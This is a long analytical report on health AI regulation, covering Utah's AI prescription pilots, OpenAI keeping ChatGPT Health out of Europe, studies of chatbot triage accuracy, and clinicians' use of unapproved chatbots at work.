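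In Utah, a physician approves each of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, reviews renewals for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then checks a monthly sample, according to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that the state promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

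In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The medical board, which only advises the state, had learned of the agreement after it was in place. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the program's five-member oversight board was made up of AI specialists and had no doctors. The state replied the next day that medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch, and it refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was still checking every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the medical board's concern only for the first phase, since the pilot is meant to remove the physician's check.

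Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered about a third of those referrals unnecessary.

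The figures are encouraging, but Doctronic's own physicians produced them. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise agreement above 91% but not lower it. The sample is also small, since the pilot was still in the phase meant for its first 250 patients. The state has begun an independent review, which should matter more than the company's figures.

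Reports also differ on how closely physicians will review the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, while Healthesystems describes a contract under which physicians review them all. If 3% of 1,000 renewals were doubtful, a full review would include all 30, and a 10% sample would include about three.

About three months into the pilot, Utah had recorded no serious safety incidents, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic used a published rating scale to assess the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate or lower. The state had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to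 ordinary users unlikely.

A second agreement, with the virtual clinic Legion Health, covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must hand the patient over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91%, or even its 97% after a second opinion, would be too low, although the two companies may not count disagreements in the same way. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them, which partly addresses Morgan's point about accountability. On 2 December 2026 Legion was still planning to begin its pilot by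 the end of the year (Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

Utah added three more pilots in October. One lets Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The others cover prescription renewals and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). All three could eventually operate without a human reviewing each decision (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

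### Whether permission drew people away from general chatbots

Nobody appears to have measured whether Utah's pilots reduce shadow use, and the pilots are poorly suited to showing it. A general chatbot can't send a prescription to a pharmacy, so Doctronic mostly replaces a call to a clinic. It could reduce shadow use indirectly, since a patient who is running out of an antidepressant may ask ChatGPT whether to stop suddenly or stretch the remaining pills, and a quick renewal removes the need to ask. But the first phase was designed for only 250 patients. If Utah's roughly 2.5 million adults ask AI about health at the national monthly rate of 29% that KFF found, more than 700,000 of them do so each month.

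ElizaChat offers the better test, because its pupils could otherwise take the same worries to a general chatbot. The pilot would need to include a survey of what pupils were using before and after the app arrived, and a comparison with pupils in districts that had not yet received it, which the phased introduction makes possible. Utah is more likely than Nevada to produce an answer, because Nevada forbids its public schools to hand counselling work to AI.

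The effect of Utah's chatbot law is harder to measure. Therapy apps were already available in most states, so the law did not give Utah a product that most other states lacked. It may have given makers more legal certainty, but any resulting change in what people use would take years to appear. National surveys include too few people in Illinois to measure such a change, and even fewer in Utah.

### A study that would settle the question

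No published study compares chatbot use, therapy visits or crisis contacts before and after any of these laws. There is evidence that Ash left Illinois and that general chatbots did not. An ordinary survey would probably not detect people switching to general chatbots, even if they did. If 1% of Illinois adults had been using apps that left, and half of them moved to a general chatbot, use of general chatbots for emotional support would rise by half a percentage point. To detect that reliably by comparing Illinois with a neighbouring state before and after the law, a researcher would have to survey about 235,000 adults in each state each time.

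A better study would recruit people in Illinois who tried to sign up for Ash and received the notice, along with people who signed up in the same weeks in Indiana, Missouri or Wisconsin. Ash's operator could identify and invite both groups. They wanted the same app at the same time, so they should be much more alike than app users and the general population. Researchers would ask what each person was already using, then follow up after three and six months to record use of general chatbots, visits to a professional, and scores on a standard depression questionnaire. The share of the Illinois group who increased their use of general chatbots, minus the same share in the comparison group, would give an estimate of displaced use. Comparing depression scores would show whether the Illinois group ended up worse off.

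With 400 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share who see a therapist or rely on ChatGPT. Suicide attempts would be too rare to compare. Ash has an interest in showing that the ban failed, so independent researchers should hold the data and publish their plan in advance. People who answer a survey from an app that has just refused them may be angrier than those who ignore it. This would bias their answers about the law more than their answers about what they use.

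Researchers could then use public records to test for larger effects. The St. Louis area is useful because it spans Illinois and Missouri. Its residents share much of the same news and many of the same therapists, but the ban applies only in Illinois. Insurance claims would show whether more people on the Illinois side started therapy, as supporters of the ban would hope. Full caseloads would hide some of that effect, so the researchers would also need to count people on waiting lists.

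Crisis contacts are harder to interpret. A rise in calls to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, might mean that more people were in danger, or that more people were asking for help, perhaps because a general chatbot had given them the number. Researchers should compare calls with emergency visits for self-harm in the same counties. A rise in both would be worrying, while more calls and fewer visits would suggest that people were getting help sooner.

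## Health chatbots withheld from Europe

ChatGPT Health lets ChatGPT answer questions using a person's own medical records and fitness data. OpenAI kept it out of Europe, although no European regulator has banned it. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 7 January, offered a waitlist only to users outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

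Europeans kept ordinary ChatGPT and lost nothing they had been using, unlike anyone in Illinois who was relying on an app that left the state. No regulator on either side of the Atlantic had cleared ChatGPT Health, so it was not an approved tool. Rules seem to have delayed the health version of a general chatbot while leaving the general version available, and it is unclear whether Europeans are worse off for it.

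### Availability in December 2026

On 23 July OpenAI opened its ChatGPT health service to all logged-in adults in the United States. It remained blocked in Germany, the rest of the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany*. Before the July launch, users in all other supported countries were eligible for the waitlist, according to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* (2026), but its later help page, *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), limits the service to the United States.

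In mid-November OpenAI still had no timeline for offering ChatGPT Health outside the United States, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026). Later that month the service reached Android phones, again only in the United States, according to *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the company's release notes of 19 November. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots, its assistants that work across a user's apps and act without being asked, to the EEA, Britain and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI was evidently able to launch an ambitious general assistant in Europe while Health remained limited to the United States.

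OpenAI has given only a general reason for withholding ChatGPT Health from the UK and EU. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reports the company's confirmation that people there would have no access until it had worked through additional compliance measures. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) gave the same explanation, and neither account names a rule. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, wrote in March that the company had offered no specific public explanation (*The Health AI Agent Rush*, 2026).

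Regulation is probably only part of the reason. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity launched their own health products between January and March and limited them to the United States. These products get medical records through American intermediaries that connect to American hospitals. Even without EU rules, a patient in Munich could not link her hospital's records to ChatGPT until someone built the connection. The January waitlist is better evidence that rules mattered, because OpenAI admitted users from other countries without record-linking but excluded Europe. The lack of a European records network alone could explain much of the gap since July, but not why Europeans can't link the fitness data on their iPhones.

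### The rules that probably apply

Three sets of European rules could have caused the delay. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, forbids companies to process health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Christakis thinks this ban almost certainly covers reading someone's medical records. But companies can obtain explicit consent, and Christakis notes that the January version already showed new users a consent screen with equally prominent buttons to accept and decline. OpenAI would also have to assess the privacy risks beforehand, but that would hardly take a year.

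The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is the more expensive obstacle, if ChatGPT Health's intended use brings it under the regulation. Christakis doubts that OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment would settle that question if the product's functions, outputs and presentation point to a medical purpose. Martin and Peile have a similar doubt about the disclaimer under American law. European regulators have not ruled on ChatGPT Health, but OpenAI may expect them to be less tolerant than the FDA.

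The third is the EU's AI Act, which adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. It can't be the main explanation, because OpenAI also left out Britain and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply.

### How a design choice changes the device class

The MDR sorts medical software into four classes by how much harm a wrong answer could do. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) applied these rules to a chatbot that would help people at home after a stroke. Researchers in human–computer interaction listed the design choices and judged the legal effect of each, and four legal scholars then reviewed the analysis until everyone agreed.

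| Class | What the software does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Has no medical purpose, like a general chatbot | Nobody, under the MDR |
| I | Has a medical purpose that no higher class covers, like a fertility calculator | The maker |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors the body's processes | An outside certifier, which reviews some of the documents |
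| IIb | Does so where an error could seriously worsen someone's health | An outside certifier, which also audits the maker |
| III | Does so where an error could cause death or irreversible harm | An outside certifier, with full audits |

Makers of medical devices in class IIa or above must supply clinical evidence and run a formal quality system. An AI product in those classes also automatically counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so a single design choice can subject it to both sets of duties.

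Marsfeldt and colleagues found that a chatbot's role, how directly it tells people what to do, and whether it sends messages unprompted can all change its legal status. If a stroke survivor asks about blood pressure, a chatbot that explains what the two numbers mean is giving general information and probably isn't a medical device. If it reads her last ten measurements and tells her that her tablets aren't working, it is informing a decision about treatment, which puts it in at least class IIa. A regulator could argue for class III because a second stroke could kill her.

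The boundaries between the classes are less clear than the table suggests. One of the paper's examples of class IIa is software that lists recommended cancer treatments based on a patient's history, yet a wrong cancer treatment would seem likely to cause serious harm. A company planning a launch has to guess how a certifier would classify its product.

ChatGPT Health has moved towards the regulated end of this scale since January. Its help page now describes proactive updates when new medical records arrive or when ChatGPT detects a new trend in the user's Apple Health data. An app that tracks someone's sleep and activity and reports changes unprompted looks more like monitoring than one that answers questions. Such features make the product more useful to Americans, but they also make it harder to sell in Europe without certification.

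Ordinary ChatGPT will also comment on ten blood pressure readings if a European types them in, yet the MDR does not cover it. Europeans had no certified chatbot to use instead. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a review of 1,055 customised health chatbots built on generative AI. None had European, American or Australian approval as of September 2024, although 59% were presented as medical experts.

### Christakis's argument about privacy

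Christakis's complaint concerns the privacy settings that came with the January version, which kept health conversations in a separate space within ChatGPT. OpenAI did not train its models on these conversations, and memories created there did not carry over to other chats. Christakis argues that none of these protections would have raised a new legal problem in Europe, because they only add safeguards to conversations that people there already have with ChatGPT. Linking records and apps is what triggers the rules.

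OpenAI could therefore have offered the protected space everywhere first, then added record-linking where the law allowed. Instead it bundled the two, which shut Europeans out of both. Christakis finds it paradoxical that the people with the strongest data protection law couldn't use the most private version of the chatbot. They could still turn off training on their chats in ordinary ChatGPT's settings, so they mainly missed a safer default, though that matters a great deal to someone typing in a panic.

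The argument is largely persuasive on privacy law but less so on device law. Christakis accepts that a product's presentation counts as evidence of a medical purpose. A space called "Health", which ChatGPT suggests whenever someone mentions a symptom, might look medical to a regulator even with no records attached. Christakis's proposed Sealed Mode mostly avoids this problem because it would protect any sensitive conversation, including one about a legal dispute.

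OpenAI's July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), reports that among people with access to the separate health space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. People asked about an allergy while planning dinner, for example, and didn't switch to the health space. A protected space that Europeans had to enter would probably have missed most of their health conversations too. To work, the protection would have to start automatically when the subject turns to health.

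OpenAI dropped the separate space for health chats, and since July Americans have been able to use their linked records in any chat. Conversations that use those records are still exempt from training, but other health conversations follow the user's ordinary training setting. Health conversations can also create memories that ChatGPT uses elsewhere. An American who links no records now has roughly the same privacy settings as a European. The privacy gap that Christakis described in March has largely closed because OpenAI weakened the protections in the American version.

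Christakis had asked whether the privacy promises made at launch would survive once companies wanted to earn money from these products. The promises did loosen, though OpenAI gave convenience, rather than money, as its reason. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using linked records. From September, new connections followed the user's general plug-in setting, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. European law would not have prevented every such change, but it would have given users a regulator to complain to. Christakis points out that American users depend mostly on each company's own policy.

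### The triage test

Europeans are worse off without ChatGPT Health only if it gives better advice than the chatbot they already have. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York, ran the best-known test of the product, and the results were discouraging. They tested its triage, or how well it judges how urgently a patient needs care (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

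Clinicians wrote 60 short descriptions of patients across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health on each description under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether relatives played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health did best on moderately urgent cases and worst on the least and most urgent ones. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended that patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, or with failing breathing get checked within 24 to 48 hours.

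In borderline cases, the odds that the chatbot would change its recommendation rose almost twelvefold when family or friends minimised the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. If the chance of a change would otherwise have been 10%, this raises it to about 57%, with a margin of error of roughly 30% to 80%. The chatbot's crisis messages for people with suicidal thoughts were also inconsistent, and appeared more often when the person described no specific method than when they did.

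The 52% rate is less reliable than it would be if the 960 responses were independent. All 16 versions of a case share the same underlying illness, so a chatbot that misjudges ketoacidosis in one version will tend to misjudge it in the others. The more exact figure in a later retest, 51.6%, could come from as few as four emergencies, with 33 wrong answers out of 64. The rate would have been much lower if the clinicians had written more stroke cases and fewer ketoacidosis cases. The finding that the chatbot can send someone with ketoacidosis home for a day is solid, but the rate at which it misses emergencies in general is uncertain.

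Ramaswamy and colleagues' study also did not compare ChatGPT Health with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show which is safer. In the published peer review, a reviewer suggested that the model's tendency towards middling answers probably came from its training data. If so, the weakness is in the underlying model, and a European asking ordinary ChatGPT about the same symptoms would have encountered it too.

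OpenAI did not mention the study in its July announcement. It reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, was meaningfully better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that physicians had tested the service extensively before release. It added that ChatGPT can still make mistakes. These are the company's own evaluations, and better results on them do not necessarily mean better results on the cases that went wrong at Mount Sinai.

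### Later tests

Some of the failures may come from the format of the original test, which required the chatbot to choose one letter from a list of urgency levels. A chatbot might tell a patient to "see a doctor tomorrow, but go to hospital now if you are struggling to breathe", but a single letter can express only one of those recommendations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, once in the rigid format and once as messages that a patient might write. It also reran the prompts on which ChatGPT Health had failed and repeated the original protocol more closely. The paper concludes that both the format and the models' ability contributed to the measured failure.

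It cites related work on models whose internals researchers can inspect. The parts of those models that respond to medical content were active while the models read the patient's story in both formats, but inactive when the models chose a letter. The models seem to have processed the medical facts without fully using them in the choice.

The chatbot could just as well do worse in real use than in the test. Clinicians wrote the test descriptions and included the important facts, but a frightened patient may leave out a symptom that would have changed the answer. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, thinks the test that matters is triage in real situations, where human clinicians still do better (Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). The Mount Sinai team also plans to examine children's care, medication safety and languages other than English, according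 to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. The language work matters most for Europe, where most people would not describe their symptoms in English.

A more recent test covers the kind of chatbot that Europeans can use. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put questions about breathing problems to three general chatbots and compared their advice with a level of urgency set in advance. Among the 50 high-risk cases, each chatbot under-triaged the following number:

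| General chatbot | High-risk cases under-triaged | Severely under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 5 |

Ordinary ChatGPT's 8% and the health version's 52% are not directly comparable, because the models, illnesses and scoring all differ. The 8% also comes from only 50 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. In the table, Grok missed nearly three times as many high-risk cases as ChatGPT, so the choice of general chatbot matters.

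Since July, Health has run on the same models as the rest of ChatGPT, so any remaining safety difference comes mainly from the linked records. These could help, because a chatbot that knows someone takes a blood thinner can warn against aspirin. Christakis acknowledges that advice which ignores a patient's medicines may do harm. But the records could also mislead, since OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Nobody appears to have published a test of the same patients with and without their records. In terms of the harm formula, ordinary ChatGPT is an unusually close substitute for nearly all Europeans who would have used Health, and the evidence doesn't show which of the two is riskier.

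### What Europeans ask ordinary chatbots

OpenAI reported in January that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and in July that the number had passed 300 million. The number rose about 30% in half a year, while only a limited group had the health service. Neither announcement gives a figure for Europe. Press reports add some confusion. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* claims that 40 million American adults use the health service each day, but Christakis gives 40 million as the number of people, not just Americans, who take health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

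If Europeans made up a tenth of the 300 million, about 30 million of them would be asking ChatGPT about their health every week. The tenth is a guess to show the scale, and OpenAI could easily replace it with the real figure.

The testers' behaviour gives a rough idea of how much of this use the delay could have caused. If Europeans had received the January version and behaved as the testers did, more than 70 of every 100 health conversations would still have taken place in ordinary ChatGPT. At most 30 of every 100 now held there would therefore be displaced use, and the rest parallel use. The true share of displaced use is probably lower, because people who join a waitlist for a health service are keener on it than most. The estimate also covers only ChatGPT Health, and a certified chatbot that a family doctor recommended might draw more people away from the general one.

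Displaced use would now involve Europeans photographing lab reports or downloading hospital letters and uploading them to ordinary ChatGPT. The advice may be nearly as good as what Americans get, but the user's ordinary training setting determines whether OpenAI can train on the uploaded documents, whereas OpenAI exempts Americans' linked records from training regardless of that setting. Comparing how often Europeans and Americans uploaded medical documents before and after July would show whether the delay had this effect, but only OpenAI has the data.

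### Britain's National Commission

Britain has meanwhile been rethinking its rules. On 10 September its device regulator published the recommendations of a commission led by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner (MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026)). In public dialogues, large surveys and a call for evidence, people said that they wanted healthcare to catch up with other sectors, but also wanted clear accountability when AI is involved. The commission's chairs want a system that brings safe and effective products to patients while "keeping out those that are unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready".

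The recommendations fall into three groups. The first is about regulating products in proportion to their risk throughout their life. This suits approved chatbots better than a single check before launch. ChatGPT Health lost its separate space within seven months of its announcement, so a certificate based on the January version would have described a product that no longer existed.

The second group concerns responsibility across the health system, and the third concerns trust and transparency. Shared responsibility, like rules aimed at particular uses, does little for a patient who opens ChatGPT at home. Even if an unready product is kept out of the health service, as the chairs want, she can still use its general version on her phone. The delegates at the MHRA's February workshop were trying to address this kind of use, and wanted unregulated models to stop giving medical advice.

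Christakis proposes a middle course between exclusion and open sale, which is to admit health chatbots to the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes if their privacy safeguards can be verified. In a sandbox, a company can run a product under supervision before it meets every requirement, much as Utah has allowed in its prescription pilots. Supervisors could also gather the missing safety evidence there by requiring OpenAI to answer the same patients' questions with and without their records, and having doctors judge the advice without knowing which answers drew on the records.

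## Doctors who use unapproved chatbots at work

Some doctors in the EU use ordinary ChatGPT at work. They are subject to the same medical device law that may have kept ChatGPT Health from their patients, but their training lets them catch some of a chatbot's mistakes. Shadow use by doctors depends on hospital policy as well as the law, because a hospital can forbid ChatGPT, supply a replacement or do neither.

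### What Swedish doctors used ChatGPT for

Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians. A polling company had invited 557 physicians who already used AI at work, and it paid those who finished the questionnaire about $148 each. The questions were about how AI had changed their work and what had influenced their decision to use it, and none mentioned unauthorised tools. The researchers noticed only while sorting the answers that physicians were describing tools their employers had never approved, mostly ChatGPT on private devices and personal accounts.

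Some physicians used ChatGPT as a second opinion, especially for rare conditions and puzzling symptoms. One entered a patient's de-identified history, examination findings and test results and received a list of possible diagnoses. Another found that it handled difficult symptoms better in English than in Swedish. Physicians also used it for paperwork, such as turning complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow, and to keep up with research. Others used it out of curiosity, and several had programmed their own tools.

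Some physicians feared that they would rely on AI and forget what they knew, and that younger colleagues would never gain their own experience. One worried that physicians might become "unable to make decisions without AI". Physicians also had little time to learn when to use these tools, and no local technical support. Some consulted ChatGPT about rare cases, where a doctor's training protects patients least because the doctor may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

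The answers only partly support Petersson and colleagues' conclusion that physicians mainly use these tools to make up for the lack of approved ones. Physicians listed things they needed, such as reminders about tests and help choosing between drugs, but none wrote about whether they wanted an approved tool. Some would also have used ChatGPT out of curiosity, whatever their hospital offered. The study excluded physicians who did not use AI, and it did not count how often each purpose came up, so it can't show how common shadow use was. The answers also date from December 2023 and January 2024, when ChatGPT was much weaker and hospital chatbots were new.

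### Whether device law forbids it

Petersson and colleagues call this use of ChatGPT unauthorised because the physicians' employers had neither bought nor approved it, and no one had assessed it under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. They therefore treat clinical use as a clear breach of the regulation, and paperwork, research and experiments mostly as matters for the hospital.

The argument about employers is sound, but the one about device law is less certain. OpenAI declares no medical purpose for ordinary ChatGPT, so a doctor who asks it about a rash is using a general product for a medical task, much like a doctor who uses a search engine. The doctor is still responsible for the decision, but ChatGPT does not seem to be an uncertified medical device. Physicians who program their own tools for clinical decisions are arguably closer to a breach, because they make the tool and choose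 its medical purpose.

A hospital can turn shadow use into approved use by signing a contract, as several American hospitals have done, if the main obstacle is the employer's own rule. Buying a ChatGPT licence would not make the use lawful if device law forbade the use itself.

### American surveys

In a December 2025 survey of 518 health workers, reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, 17% said they had used an unauthorised AI tool, and another 40% had come across one at work but not used it. Almost half of those who used one did so to work faster. A third said they had no approved tool, or the approved one lacked functions they wanted. Curiosity was a reason for 26% of the clinicians and 10% of the administrators.

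Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate Expert AI, a clinical AI product, and advertises it at the end of the same report. The company benefits if hospitals think free chatbots are widespread and dangerous. The reasons also come from only about 88 people (17% of 518). If half of them were clinicians, about 11 clinicians gave curiosity as a reason.

The 17% is not obviously inflated, though. The same report cites another survey in which 58% of frontline health workers had used a generic, free AI tool for work in the past month. Both figures could be right, because a nurse whose hospital has no policy on ChatGPT may use it every day without considering it unauthorised.

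Independent surveys also found heavy use, though they have their own weaknesses. *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026) surveyed clinicians and medical students at a university hospital and medical school in Tucson, Arizona, in May and June 2026. Their institutions provided only one AI tool, for writing notes. Of 44 respondents, 43 had used other AI tools for work in the previous six months. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and tools for clinical decisions had 28 users each.

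Only about 2% of the roughly 2,000 people invited took part, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The true share using outside AI could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 100%, depending on how many of the others used it. The definition of outside AI was also broad enough to include Grammarly and Google's AI search. The survey is better evidence of what clinicians use outside AI for than of how many use it. More than 60% used AI to write emails and letters, and those who spent the most time on clinical work often used it for help with diagnosis.

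For *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, Carter (2026) surveyed 1,136 American nurses in June and July 2026. Of these, 65% had used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for work in the past year. Carter did not separate personal accounts from hospital-provided ones, so some of this was approved use. The nurses came from a commercial panel, and 40 of them reported no use at work in the past year but also weekly or daily use for clinical tasks. Carter attributes this to the different wording of the two questions, but some of the 40 may have answered carelessly.

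### British doctors and note-taking software

The best evidence on British doctors comes from *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025), a January 2025 survey of 1,005 general practitioners. It found that 25% had used generative AI in their clinical work, up from 20% a year earlier. Of the 249 users, 35% had used it for notes after appointments, 27% for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options.

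Not all of this was shadow use. Of the 249, 44 had used Heidi, a program built to write medical notes, and others had used Microsoft Copilot, which some practices may have supplied. The 176 who had used ChatGPT, about 18% of all the GPs surveyed, are a better estimate of how many used a general chatbot. The sample came from a website for doctors and may overrepresent those who are comfortable with technology.

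Only 35 of these GPs (3%) said that their employer had prohibited generative AI, while 85% said that their employer had not encouraged it and 95% had received no training from their employer. The GPs whose employers had prohibited it were more likely to use it. The published test result implies that about 15 of the 35 did, compared with about 8 if they had used it at the same rate as other GPs. Petersson and colleagues suggest that bans may push doctors towards informal use, which fits this result. But practices may also have introduced bans because their doctors were already using ChatGPT, and a doctor who uses it is more likely to have noticed the ban.

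In August 2026, TechRadar's *'Patients are ready for this'* reported a more recent and much higher figure from a survey by the maker of Heidi, which sells AI to National Health Service (NHS) staff. The survey found that 90% of NHS staff use AI at work.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has concentrated on note-taking software known as ambient scribes. It published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* in April 2025. In June its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned the health service that products breaking its standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The hospital trust, GP practice or individual clinician would be legally liable for using them, according to Patient Safety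 Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025).

Ambient scribes are not general chatbots, so using an unapproved scribe does not count as shadow use here. But the warning could have caused some shadow use, because a GP who stopped using a non-compliant scribe could dictate notes to ChatGPT instead of buying a compliant scribe or going back to typing.

The official standard has also changed since the warning. In June 2025 NHS England required any scribe that summarises consultations to be registered as at least a class I medical device, according to SSLMCs, a body representing local GPs. Under the device regulator's 2026 guidance, scribes that only summarise are not medical devices, and NHS England and the regulator wrote to hospital trusts about it in July (NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026)). Some products may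 therefore have broken the 2025 standard only because they lacked a registration that they did not need under the later guidance.

Doctors can now find compliant scribes more easily. By March 2026 NHS England had published a list of 19 suppliers, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). Suppliers certify their own compliance, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, so being listed is weaker assurance than passing an independent test. Counting the unapproved scribes in use before and after the list came out would show how many doctors had used them because they lacked an approved one, but nobody appears to have done this.

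### When a restriction is the cause

Clinicians may turn to a general chatbot because their employer offers no approved tool, because the approved tool is worse, or because they don't know the rules. A restriction has clearly pushed them to it only if it is the reason they have no approved tool. In Healthcare Brew's *'Shadow AI' continues to lurk in healthcare settings*, Andy Fanning, who runs the healthcare company Optura, attributes unapproved use to years of limited technology budgets. If a hospital can't afford a chatbot, its doctors' use of ChatGPT isn't the result of a restriction. The Tucson clinicians had no approved tool for diagnosis, but Pungitore and Mosier don't explain why.

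OpenEvidence, a free American chatbot for doctors that draws only on medical journals and clinical data, is the clearest case of a tool that disappeared because of regulation. The company claims that 40% of American doctors use it daily, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. By early May 2026 it had withdrawn the chatbot from the EU and Britain. In a notice reproduced in HLRNet's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the EU's AI Act among the rules that concerned it. Doctors chose the tool for themselves, and few European hospitals are likely to have formally adopted it. But a doctor in Madrid who relied on it to check drug interactions now has to use something else, and ChatGPT is the easiest substitute. If Swiss doctors kept access, researchers could compare their use of general chatbots with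 that of doctors in neighbouring Austria, but no such comparison appears to exist.

Where an approved tool exists but is worse than ChatGPT, blocking probably doesn't cause most ChatGPT use, since doctors who prefer ChatGPT would use it anyway. Improving the approved tool would help more than relaxing a rule. The effects of blocking and of a worse tool are harder to separate when the hospital's own security rules make its tool worse, for example by blocking internet search.

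Some staff don't know what their employer allows. Alex Tyrrell, Wolters Kluwer's chief technology officer for health, told Healthcare Brew that staff who break the rules often do so unintentionally. A nurse who has never heard of a rule can't have turned to ChatGPT because of it, so this use is parallel too. In Carter's survey, 21% of nurses did not know whether their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, and another 33% said it had none.

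In Carter's results, nurses who were unsure whether a policy existed had 38% lower odds of using generative AI than similar nurses whose workplace had no policy. If 65% of nurses at workplaces without a policy used it, about 54% of the unsure nurses would. The results therefore don't suggest that not knowing the rules increases use. The difference may exist because nurses who never use AI have no reason to look up the policy.

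These distinctions limit how much of the shadow use in the Wolters Kluwer survey could be displaced. The third of users who lacked an approved tool or wanted a better one make up about 6% of all respondents. Only use by those with no approved tool could clearly be displaced, and the survey combined the two groups. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports that most employees in other industries also use generative AI for work, often with public tools that their employer has not approved. Many of them face no medical rules, so much of the shadow use in hospitals would probably happen whatever the medical rules were.

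### Hospital bans and approved replacements

Some health systems have tried to stop shadow use by banning public chatbots. Health New Zealand told mental health staff in the Rotorua Lakes district that using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for clinical notes could lead to disciplinary action, according to an automated news summary, *Health NZ staff told to stop using ChatGPT to write clinical notes*. In June 2023 Vanderbilt University Medical Center blocked public chatbots on its networks, forbade staff to share its data with them from any other network, and offered its own secure version of ChatGPT instead.

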